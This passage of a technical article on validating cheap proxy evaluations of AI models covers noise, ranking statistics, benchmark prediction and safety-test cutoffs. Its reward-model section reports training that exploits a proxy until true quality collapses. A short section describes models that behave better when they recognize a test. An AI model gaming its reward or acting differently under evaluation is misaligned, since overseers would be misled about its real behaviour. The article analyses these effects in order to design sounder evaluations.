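- signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar amounts of computation
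- noise = standard deviation / mean of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. One model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Repeating the whole training run would measure noise more directly, but it is expensive. To test whether variation between checkpoints can stand in for variation between runs, researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the final checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R-squared of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order.

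Heineman and colleagues used models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how 25 data recipes would rank at 1 billion parameters. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly. They chose their definition of signal from about 20 candidates because it gave the strongest correlation, but the standard deviation divided by the mean did almost as well.

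They also fitted scaling laws to models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's scores were noisier, with a correlation of 0.65. If a prediction's error is smaller than the noise in the large model's score, the prediction is accurate partly by luck.

Heineman and colleagues tested three ways of improving the ratio.

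**Filtering subtasks.** The researchers ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. With 16 of the 57 subjects, decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher than with the full benchmark. On AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, using six subtasks raised it by 5 points. The researchers could see the results for every subset size, so the gains would probably be smaller on new recipes. They also suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with many labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected there by chance.

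Using the average of a model's last few checkpoints instead of the final one raised decision accuracy for the combined 30-benchmark score from 68.9% to 71.3%. On the individual benchmarks in the main results, the change ranged from −0.9 to +1.6 points. Averaging also reduced scaling-law error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. It requires no extra training, so it is worth doing even for a small gain.

Bits per byte measures how low a probability a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Replacing the usual score with bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks and scaling-law error on 73%. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the usual score and the second is for bits per byte. The decision accuracies are for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

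| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Scaling-law error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |

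The 90% for Minerva MATH is the accuracy of predicting the large models' bits per byte, not how many problems they solve, a change of target like the one in *DataDecide*. SQuAD shows that a high ratio is not enough for accurate prediction. Its scores separate models clearly, but the models' order at one size poorly predicts their order at another, and reducing noise can't fix that.

### What a few candidates can show

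If a proxy had no relation to the target, Kendall's tau would still vary around zero from one set of n candidates to another, with a standard deviation of

√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))].

*PACE* has 14 candidates and *DataDecide* has 25. The last column of the table gives the decision accuracy that a useless proxy would exceed about one time in 20.

| Candidates | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau | Equivalent number of independent pairs | Useless proxy's decision accuracy, 1 time in 20 |
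|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 15 | 0.35 | 8 | 79% |
| 14 | 91 | 0.20 | 25 | 67% |
| 25 | 300 | 0.14 | 49 | 62% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.07 | 217 | 56% |

The 300 pairs formed from 25 candidates are not independent, because each candidate appears in 24 of them. If the proxy badly misjudges one candidate, it gets many of that candidate's pairs wrong. The share of heads in 300 coin flips has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, while the decision accuracy of a proxy that ranks 25 candidates at random has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Treating the pairs as separate trials therefore gives a margin of error that is far too narrow.

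In the running example, a random order of the six models would rank them at least as well as P 7% of the time and at least as well as S 36% of the time. It would match Q's perfect ranking one time in 720.

A *bootstrap* over candidates estimates the uncertainty of a result that isn't due to chance alone:

1. Draw n candidates at random from the n in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the measure for this draw, ignoring pairs that match a candidate with itself.
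3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap range for P's decision accuracy of 80% is 38% to 100%. The low values come from draws that consist mostly of A, B and C. Q made no mistakes, so every draw gives 100% and its range is 100% to 100%. Six models are too few to justify that certainty, so a bootstrap should not be the only check on such a small study.

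Related candidates add less information than the same number of independent ones. Of Provenzano's 69 proxies, 55 are combinations of the other 14. The rank correlation between two measures of the proxies' quality was 0.69 for all 69 (bootstrap interval 0.52 to 0.80) and 0.50 for the 14 basic ones (−0.10 to 0.90). When a study includes several versions of the same model, resampling whole model families instead of single models is a more cautious way to bootstrap.

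With normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.74 from 14 candidates has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.91, so the interval for the squared correlation is about 0.12 to 0.83. Mean absolute error is more stable. With 14 candidates, its standard error is about a fifth of its value if the errors are normal and independent.

Top-one accuracy is the least precise measure, because each set of candidates gives only one result. S ranked the best of six models first, which a random choice would do one time in six. Estimating a top-one accuracy of about 80% to within 10 points requires roughly 60 independent decisions, such as choices on unrelated benchmarks or in separate rounds of development. A bootstrap doesn't add independent decisions. About two-thirds of its draws from the running example would include A, and S would rank A first in all of them.

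Regret from a single set is just as uncertain, partly because noise affects which candidate appears best. A leads C by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is 6.6 points if the models' successes are unrelated, so P's choice of C may not have been a mistake.

### Reporting the best of many proxies

A developer who tries many proxies and reports the best will overstate how good it is. If ten unrelated proxies are all useless and each ranks 14 candidates, the highest of their ten taus will average about 0.31, a decision accuracy of 65%. With 80 useless proxies, the highest will average about 0.49, or 74%. Ranking more candidates reduces the problem, and with 25 candidates the best of 80 averages 0.35, or 67%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy above 85% that Patel and colleagues reported for the best of their 80 statistics.

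The same selection bias arises when developers choose which proxies to consider. Provenzano had added 20 of the 69 proxies partly because their effects had a high observed correlation with profit. In a later test of methods for ranking proxies, ranking by observed correlation scored 0.249 with those 20 included and 0.191 without them. Selection bias would produce a drop, but the scores of two other methods fell by about the same amount, so the smaller set of proxies may explain part of it.

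Testing the chosen proxy on held-out candidates avoids this bias. If there are too few candidates to hold any out, the developer can shuffle the target scores among the candidates and repeat the whole search, including every proxy tried. Doing this many times shows how well the best proxy can appear to predict the target by chance alone.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Decision accuracy takes no account of noise, but *soft pairwise accuracy*, which WMT adopted for translation metrics in 2024, does. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, define it as the average over all pairs of systems of

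1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|.

Each p comes from a permutation test. The test randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores on each sentence, then recalculates the difference between their averages. It repeats this 1,000 times, and p is the share of differences at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, 0.5 means no evidence either way, and a value near 1 favours the second system.

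For A and C in the running example, a similar calculation gives a p of about 0.27 from the target scores and 0.62 from P. Ordinary decision accuracy gives P no credit for this pair, because P ranks C higher and the target ranks A higher. Soft pairwise accuracy gives P 1 − |0.27 − 0.62| = 0.65, since neither evaluation provides strong evidence. If the target scores gave 0.01 and a proxy gave 0.40, the two would agree on the winner, but the proxy would get only 0.61 because it missed a clear difference.

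Thompson and colleagues tested soft pairwise accuracy on translation data from 2022 and 2023. On the 2022 English–German data, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, including a five-way tie, while the soft version gave each metric a different score. On average over six data sets, the soft version produced 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. Its ranking of the metrics also changed less when the researchers left out some translation systems. These results don't prove that its ranking is more accurate, because the true ranking of the metrics is unknown.

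WMT kept the measure in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared it with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The two differed by at most 0.033 for any metric and ranked the metrics in much the same order, but the soft version divided them into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10. They also note as a technical problem that the measure averages sentence scores, which isn't how BLEU and some other metrics score a whole system.

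*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* calls soft pairwise accuracy a heuristic, because a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. With enough sentences, even a tiny difference has a p near 0 or 1, and soft pairwise accuracy then gives almost the same result as ordinary pairwise accuracy. In the paper's tests, it distinguished more pairs of metrics than Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau on all six data sets, but fewer than Pearson's r. Outliers can inflate Pearson's r, however, so this result doesn't make it the better choice. Their effect on soft pairwise accuracy is limited because p must stay between 0 and 1.

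### Noise that both scores share

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the proxy and target scores are unrelated. If both scores come from the same items or users, chance variation in that sample can raise or lower both together, which inflates the correlation between them.

Companies that run online experiments face this problem when they choose a proxy. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of its service to randomly chosen groups of customers. It may care most about long-term profit, which is slow and noisy to measure, so it looks for a faster measure whose effects matched those on profit in past experiments. But if one group happens to include more keen shoppers, both its clicks and its profit will be higher even if the two versions work equally well. The covariance across experiments is therefore

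observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors.

Provenzano compared 69 proxies for profit using 262 experiments on one consumer platform, typically with over 2 million customers in each group. He ranked the proxies by their correlation with profit in half of the experiments. In the other half, he measured the average effect on profit when each proxy showed a significant improvement. The Spearman correlation between his ranking and these average effects was 0.562 when he used the same customers to check the proxy and to measure profit, but 0.249 when he used different customers. In a simulation where no experiment had any true effect, decisions based on any of the 69 proxies still appeared to raise profit if the same customers supplied both measurements. The apparent gain practically disappeared with separate customers.

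Statistical methods can also remove shared noise. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) fits a model that separates true effects from noise and tests it on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. This kind of correction improves estimates of how closely a proxy follows the target, but Provenzano found that it can make the ranking of proxies worse.

In his worked example, the true effects of two proxies have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the target. Shared noise adds 1.0 and 0.4, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, and the better proxy leads by 0.8. Subtracting the noise exactly reduces the lead to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same, so detecting the smaller lead equally well would take 16 times as many experiments.

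The example works because the better proxy also has more shared noise. Provenzano's data showed a similar pattern, probably because a measure closely tied to profit among individual customers also tends to respond to changes as profit does. In simulations based on those data, ranking by the uncorrected correlation put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 73% and 64% for two methods that fully removed the shared noise. On the real experiments, the corrected rankings also did worse on average, though none of the individual differences was statistically significant. The result comes from one company with a very noisy target, and in the simulations correction gave better rankings when the target was more reliable or there were many more experiments. Anyone reporting the strength of the relationship should still remove the shared noise.

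Shared noise also arises when the proxy is part of the benchmark. Suppose a developer runs several equally good agents once each on 100 tasks, then uses each agent's score on 30 of them as the proxy for its score on all 100. Lucky successes on the 30 tasks count in both scores, so the expected correlation between them is about √(30/100) = 0.55, even though the agents don't differ in ability. The two scores will also rank about 68% of pairs of agents in the same order. The developer can avoid this by comparing scores on the 30 tasks with scores on the other 70, or by running the agents again on all 100 tasks to get the target scores.

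If proxy P is an automatic grader marking the same 100 answers as the benchmark, its low error has a similar explanation. A proxy that gave each model's exact long-run success rate would still differ from the measured scores by about 3.7 points on average. P differs by only 1.0 because its scores share much of the chance variation in that run.

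## New candidates and optimization against the proxy

A validation study measures how well a proxy predicts the outcome only for the candidates it included. Developers then use the proxy on models that did not exist at the time, or to pick the best of thousands of options. In either case, the relationship found in the study can fail to hold.

### Predicting stronger models

Suppose the developers in the running example had only the weaker models, D, E and F, when they fitted a line to predict benchmark scores from proxy Q. The line, 10 × the Q score − 220, passes through all three points. For C, B and A it predicts 60%, 80% and 130%, while their true scores are 66%, 68% and 70%. The average error rises from zero to 26 points, although the line still ranks the three new models correctly.

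*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested for this kind of failure on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. It compared 11 ways of predicting a new model's score from its answers to 50 questions. The simplest, random sampling, reports the model's average on 50 randomly chosen questions. The other ten also use the full results of earlier models to choose the questions, convert the answers into a predicted score, or both.

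In one test, a random 75% of the models served as the earlier models and the other 25% as the new ones, so the two groups were alike. In the other test, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar new models, 50 questions | Stronger new models, 50 questions | Stronger new models, 200 questions |
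|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sampling | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random questions, then regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| The same, keeping the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso regression | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Questions and regression optimized together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Clustered questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
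| Clustered questions, then regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the new models resembled the earlier ones, nine of the ten methods had on average over 20% less error than random sampling, and the best had 42% less. Regression on a random set of questions already achieved a 37% reduction, so choosing the questions carefully added little. When the new models were stronger, only AIPW still beat random sampling on average, by just 13%, though it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The method that had been best did worse than random sampling on all 19.

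Random sampling still works for new models because it assumes nothing about other models. If a model can solve 70% of a benchmark, its score on 50 random questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, however weak or strong it is compared with earlier models. A regression learns which questions separated the earlier models. It can't learn anything from a question they all failed, though a stronger model may solve many such questions. The regression's error was still 11.1 points with 200 questions because asking more questions doesn't correct a rule that is wrong for the new model.

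AIPW starts from the new model's average score on a random sample of questions and uses the earlier models' results only to adjust that average. Suppose a new model solves 60% of 50 questions drawn at random from a benchmark of 1,000. A regression on the earlier models' results predicts that it would solve 60% of those 50 but 70% of the other 950, which suggests that the sample was unusually hard. AIPW therefore raises the estimate by 950/1,000 of the 10-point difference, to 69.5%. If the earlier models' results don't help predict the new model's, the regression tends to predict about the same success rate for all the questions, and the estimate stays close to the sample average.

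Zhang and colleagues also write that no method beats random sampling that uses twice as many questions. Their averages support this for stronger models, where random sampling with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 had an error of 4.0. But their averages contradict it for similar models, where regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points and random sampling with 100 had an error of 3.3.

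New models can differ from earlier ones in which questions they get right, as well as in strength. Almost every method except random sampling had larger errors on models whose right and wrong answers matched those of earlier models less often, after correcting for chance agreement. On ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 questions was more accurate on average than random sampling with 100, but less accurate on the least similar models.

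These results should seriously concern anyone testing the newest systems, because developers usually build them to be better than all earlier ones. The test was harsher than routine use, though, because it left out the 20% of models between the two groups. A developer who adds each new generation to the fitting data would face a smaller gap between the fitted models and the new ones. The test also measured only absolute error, so it doesn't show whether the methods would have ranked the stronger models correctly.

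### Rankings that changed on hidden tasks

New tasks can change a ranking too. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a contest for agents that do industrial maintenance work, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. The 149 registered teams all had to use the same language model. In the planning track they could change how the agent planned its work, and in the execution track they could change how it carried out a fixed plan. Teams could see their scores on 11 public tasks. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden tasks involving new types of equipment.

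| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Spearman's rho between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The team with the best public execution score fell from 73% to 45%, and two others rose from 45% to 64%. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance. That conclusion is too strong for 13 teams and 11 tasks. A success rate of 55% measured on 11 tasks has a standard error of 15 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 21 points, so changes of this size are unremarkable. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a June position paper with the same lead author, gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and more cautiously calls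 the result only suggestive.

The planning result is firmer. Public scores predicted the hidden ranking fairly well, but the average score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. Harder tasks and teams tuning their agents to the public tasks may each explain part of the fall. Some of it probably comes from picking each team's best public entry, which favours lucky scores. The results don't show how much each cause contributed, and execution scores hardly fell even though the organizers picked those entries in the same way.

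### Why the winner's score is too high

Proxy P in the running example has no average bias, yet it overstates the score of C, its first choice, by 3 points. This is typical of selection on a noisy score, for the following reasons:

1. Each proxy score is the candidate's target score plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero and have nothing to do with quality.
2. A candidate reaches the top because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or both.
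3. The errors of the top candidates are therefore above zero on average, even though the errors of all candidates are not.
4. With more candidates, the top score is more extreme, and the error in it is larger.

If quality and error are both normally distributed, and r is the correlation between proxy and target, then on average

winner's target lead = r² × winner's proxy lead,

where each lead is the distance above the average candidate. The remaining share, 1 − r², is error. The table uses target scores with a standard deviation of 8 points and errors with one of 6, which makes r equal to 0.8. Its last column adds a rare flaw. One candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault in the proxy, so that it scores 50 points above average when it is really 30 points below.

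| Candidates compared | Winner's proxy lead | Winner's target lead | Winner's target lead with the rare flaw |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 20.7 | −11.3 |

Without the flaw, comparing more candidates still improves the result, though by less than one would expect from the proxy scores. With the flaw, comparing 1,000 candidates gives a worse result than picking one at random, because the search finds a flawed candidate 63% of the time. The flaw lowers the correlation over all candidates only from 0.80 to 0.77, and a validation study of 25 candidates would miss it about 98% of the time.

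Even without a flaw in the proxy, a correlation measured before selection doesn't apply to the candidates that remain afterward. If a developer keeps the 10% with the highest proxy scores, the correlation falls from 0.80 among all candidates to about 0.48 among those kept. Their proxy scores are closer together, but the errors in predicting the target from those scores are as large as before.

### Reward models

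Training against a proxy is a more powerful form of selection, because it keeps changing the candidate in whatever direction raises the score. The main example of such a proxy is the *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices between answers and then scores new answers in place of human judges. Developers can use it to pick one of several answers written by a language model (best-of-N sampling), or to adjust the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers (reinforcement learning).

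Researchers have long known that optimizing too hard against a proxy can make the real outcome worse. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained language models against smaller reward models. The scores given by the large model rose at first, then fell as training continued. More recently, researchers have studied whether a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, predicts how good the trained model will be.

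*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts later results depends on how the model is used. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer among four. Across 113 reward models used for best-of-16 sampling, benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average results on seven other tests.

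They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring ones did much worse, mainly because they were built from a different model than the language model being trained. For example, reward models built on Llama Instruct were a poor match for the Tulu model they trained, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself. They report the best version saved during each run, so a late decline like the one in the 2023 experiments would not appear in their results.

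The two uses differ partly because best-of-N sampling needs only the right order, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model puts every likely answer in the right order but gives them nearly equal scores, the training signal is weak. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows as the variance of these scores shrinks. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises that minimum tenfold.

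They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using another large reward model to supply the true scores. After one pass through the data, the improvement in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because the researchers included one that they had built to be perfectly accurate with low variance. In longer training, an inaccurate reward model is more likely to make the true score level off early or fall.

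Some mistakes in a reward model can help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model in which the pull towards an answer equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The pull towards the mediocre answer is about 90 times as strong as the pull towards the best one, and training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this, though an accuracy test would count it as an error.

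Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the true score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The same model supplied both the correct rankings and the true scores, so differences in human taste can't explain the weak correlation. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a mistake if all the worse answers score below the language model's average answer. This version usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

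*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that explain their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Training a language model with Qwen3-14B steadily improved it, but with RRM-32B its scores on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed even though the reward kept rising. RRM-32B had more often chosen the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a reply for its bullet points when its real merit was sympathy. On one benchmark it did so in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

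Across all seven reward models, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained model at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a stricter score that requires both the right choice and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from RRM-32B. The published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. But a developer most needs to foresee a collapse like the one with RRM-32B, which accuracy did not predict.

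*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO. Overall, accuracy is a good guide for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, it can help rule out very poor reward models but is a weak basis for choosing among decent ones.

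### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, for example by following safety rules more carefully than in ordinary use. Comparing the proxy with the target score may not reveal this, because if the model recognizes both evaluations as tests, both scores will be too favourable and can still agree closely. Developers need evidence from outside the tests, such as a review of the model's behaviour in real use.

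### Checks

To find out whether a proxy works on stronger models, developers can fit it on older or weaker candidates and test it on the newest ones. Leave-one-out testing is easier to pass, because most of the omitted models fall within the range of the others. For a model unlike any earlier one, a random sample of the expensive benchmark is a safe fallback. At the $1.19 per task that Song and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Verified, 100 random tasks would cost about $120 and give a standard error of at most 5 points. If the proxy predicted 80% and the sample gave 60%, the developer would know not to trust the prediction.

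The tasks should change as well. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents on one type of equipment and testing them on another, and rewording tasks without changing their meaning. If renaming a machine lowers an agent's score, the agent has probably not learned to solve the task.

After choosing a winner, the developer should measure it again with the expensive evaluation, on tasks that played no part in the choice. This avoids the upward bias in the score that made it the winner. Evaluating a few randomly chosen losers the same way would show whether the proxy is rejecting good candidates.

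During training, developers can have people grade a random sample of answers at regular intervals and stop if the grades fall while the reward rises. Lai and colleagues saw the collapse because they ran other tests throughout training. But if developers repeatedly use the same small set of human grades to pick the best version, they are again selecting on a noisy score, so the final version needs grades that did not influence any earlier choice.

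## Deciding whether the proxy is good enough and reporting the result

A proxy is good enough for a decision if spending the same money another way wouldn't lead to a better decision. Suppose a developer wants to pick the best of 20 candidate models. A proxy score costs $10 per candidate, and a full evaluation of 500 tasks costs $1,000. The candidates succeed on roughly half the tasks, their target scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the proxy's correlation with the target is 0.8. Model size costs nothing to look up, and its correlation with the target is 0.7.

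| How the developer chooses | Cost | Expected regret (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | $0 | 9.3 |
| Largest model | $0 | 2.8 |
| Highest proxy score | $200 | 1.9 |
| Full evaluation of four random candidates | $4,000 | 4.2 |
| Full evaluation of the four largest | $4,000 | 0.6 |
| 105 random tasks for every candidate | $4,200 | 2.3 |
| Full evaluation of the proxy's top four | $4,200 | 0.3 |
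| Full evaluation of all 20 | $20,000 | 0 |

The figures assume normally distributed scores, as in the earlier formula for expected regret. Evaluating a shortlist of four instead of relying on the proxy alone costs an extra $4,000 and recovers about 1.6 points, or $2,500 per point. Evaluating the other 16 as well costs another $15,800 and recovers only 0.3 points, or more than $50,000 per point. The right choice depends on what a point is worth. For a small internal tool, the proxy alone may be enough. A company whose product earns an extra $10,000 for each point should pay for the shortlist but not for the rest.

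The correlation is also uncertain. If the 0.8 came from 14 candidates, its 95% interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.93. If the true correlation were 0.5, choosing by the proxy alone would lose 4.7 points, while using the shortlist of four would lose about 1.4. A shortlist therefore gives some protection if the correlation was overestimated.

### What the same money buys otherwise

The proxy has to beat picking the largest model as well as picking at random. Used alone, it does 0.9 points better than picking the largest model, but the advantage shrinks to 0.3 points when full evaluations follow. That may still justify a $200 proxy, but it might not justify one that takes months to build. In the network searches described earlier, choosing the design with the most parameters often beat more elaborate proxies.

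The developer could also run a random sample of tasks from the full evaluation instead of using the proxy. For $10 per candidate, the sample would contain five tasks, which would provide almost no information for ranking candidates this close together. Matching the proxy's correlation of 0.8 would take about 130 tasks per candidate and cost $5,200 across all candidates. Fewer tasks would be enough if every candidate got the same ones, because some of the random variation from task selection would then affect them all equally.

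At the prices *PACE* reports, 100 short questions that each cost as much as an MMLU question would come to about 60 cents per model, half the price of one SWE-bench Verified task. *PACE* predicted SWE-bench Verified scores with an average error of 2.1 points. A random sample would need about 180 tasks, costing over $200, to match that accuracy for a model that solves three-quarters of the benchmark. The short questions are clearly better value for a model like those in the study, but a random sample is still safer for an unusually strong or novel model.

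Validating the proxy by scoring 14 candidates with both evaluators would cost $14,140 at the prices above. The developer would then already know which of the 14 is best, so the proxy would only start to save money in the next round. If that round had 20 new candidates, using the proxy to choose four for full evaluation would save $15,800 compared with fully evaluating all 20, which is more than the study cost. If the candidates already have full scores on a public leaderboard, the study costs almost nothing.

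### Two-stage selection

In two-stage selection, a cheap evaluator (the proxy) chooses a shortlist and an expensive one chooses the winner from it. A candidate dropped in the first stage can't come back, so the measure to check for the proxy is regret@k, where k is the length of the shortlist. The expensive evaluator has to separate a few good candidates with similar scores, so the measure to check for it is its regret among those candidates.

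In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) tested the approach on 96 policies for treating simulated patients with sepsis. Both evaluators estimated each policy's value from recorded data. The one that needs less computation, a form of importance sampling, fits a single model and uses it for every policy. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a separate series of networks for each policy. Over ten repetitions, the importance sampling estimates had an average Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the policies' true values, compared with 0.89 for fitted Q-evaluation.

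Using the cheap evaluator to shortlist 24 of the 96 policies and the expensive one to choose among them gave regret as low as, or lower than, running the expensive one on all 96. This took only about a quarter of that evaluator's computation. Shortlisting can improve the result because it may exclude a bad policy that the expensive evaluator, fitted Q-evaluation, overrates. The researchers tried several shortlist lengths and found the lowest regret at 24 and 48, so some of the improvement may be luck. They also had plentiful data from randomly chosen treatments, which real hospitals would not provide.

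The best shortlist length depends on the price of a full evaluation. In the budget above, a shortlist of two would cost $2,200 and lose about 0.8 points. The first $2,000 spent on full evaluations therefore recovers about one point, and the next $2,000 recovers about half a point.

### Pass marks

With a pass mark of 65%, proxy P in the running example classifies all six models correctly. Q ranks them perfectly, but its straight-line fit predicts 60% for B and 52% for C, so both wrongly fail. A developer could instead set a cutoff on Q's own scale. C scores 28 on Q and D scores 27, so any cutoff between the two classifies every model correctly. No cutoff works for S, because it scores D and E above B and C.

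Q's cutoff is fragile, however. If the developer had set it without C, halfway between D's 27 and B's 30, the cutoff would have been 28.5 and C's score of 28 would have fallen below it. A cutoff chosen from paired scores needs testing on held-out candidates, just as a fitted line does.

P's success was also partly luck. A proxy whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points would wrongly fail C 37% of the time, because C is only one point above the mark. It would almost never wrongly pass D, E or F, which are at least 15 points below the mark. It would classify all six models correctly in only about half of such studies.

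### When one error costs more

Developers often use a cheap safety test to decide whether to run a costlier one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, automated tests for dangerous capabilities can lead to laboratory studies or reviews by outside experts. A false alarm wastes money on an unnecessary study, while a miss could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

If p is the probability that a model is over the threshold, and the study would reliably detect this, the study is worth running when

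p × cost of a miss > cost of the study.

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a study, the developer should run the study whenever p is above 1%. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 and the proxy's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. A model with a predicted score of 48 then has about a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the developer should set the cutoff for predicted scores at 48 rather than 60.

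Among 1,000 models whose true scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, about 23 would be over the threshold. A cutoff of 60 would send about 10 models to the study and miss 16 of the 23 dangerous ones. A cutoff of 48 would send about 180 and miss fewer than one on average. The extra 170 studies would cost as much as 1.7 misses and prevent about 15.

The lower cutoff has a high false-alarm rate and classifies fewer models correctly than the cutoff of 60. A developer who chose the cutoff by overall accuracy would therefore choose 60, which is the more dangerous of the two.

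Measuring the miss rate is hard because it requires models that are actually over the threshold. P made no mistakes on the three models above its pass mark, but a proxy that misses 63% of such models would still have a 5% chance of getting all three right. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a study needs at least 59 models above the threshold and no misses. For the most dangerous capabilities there may be hardly any such models, so developers have to set the cutoff cautiously and can't confirm from data alone that it is low enough.

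### The 0.9 rule in search evaluation

Some fields use a fixed threshold instead of this reasoning. Under the search-engine convention mentioned earlier, two rankings are equivalent if their Kendall's tau is at least 0.9, which means that they order at most 5% of pairs differently.

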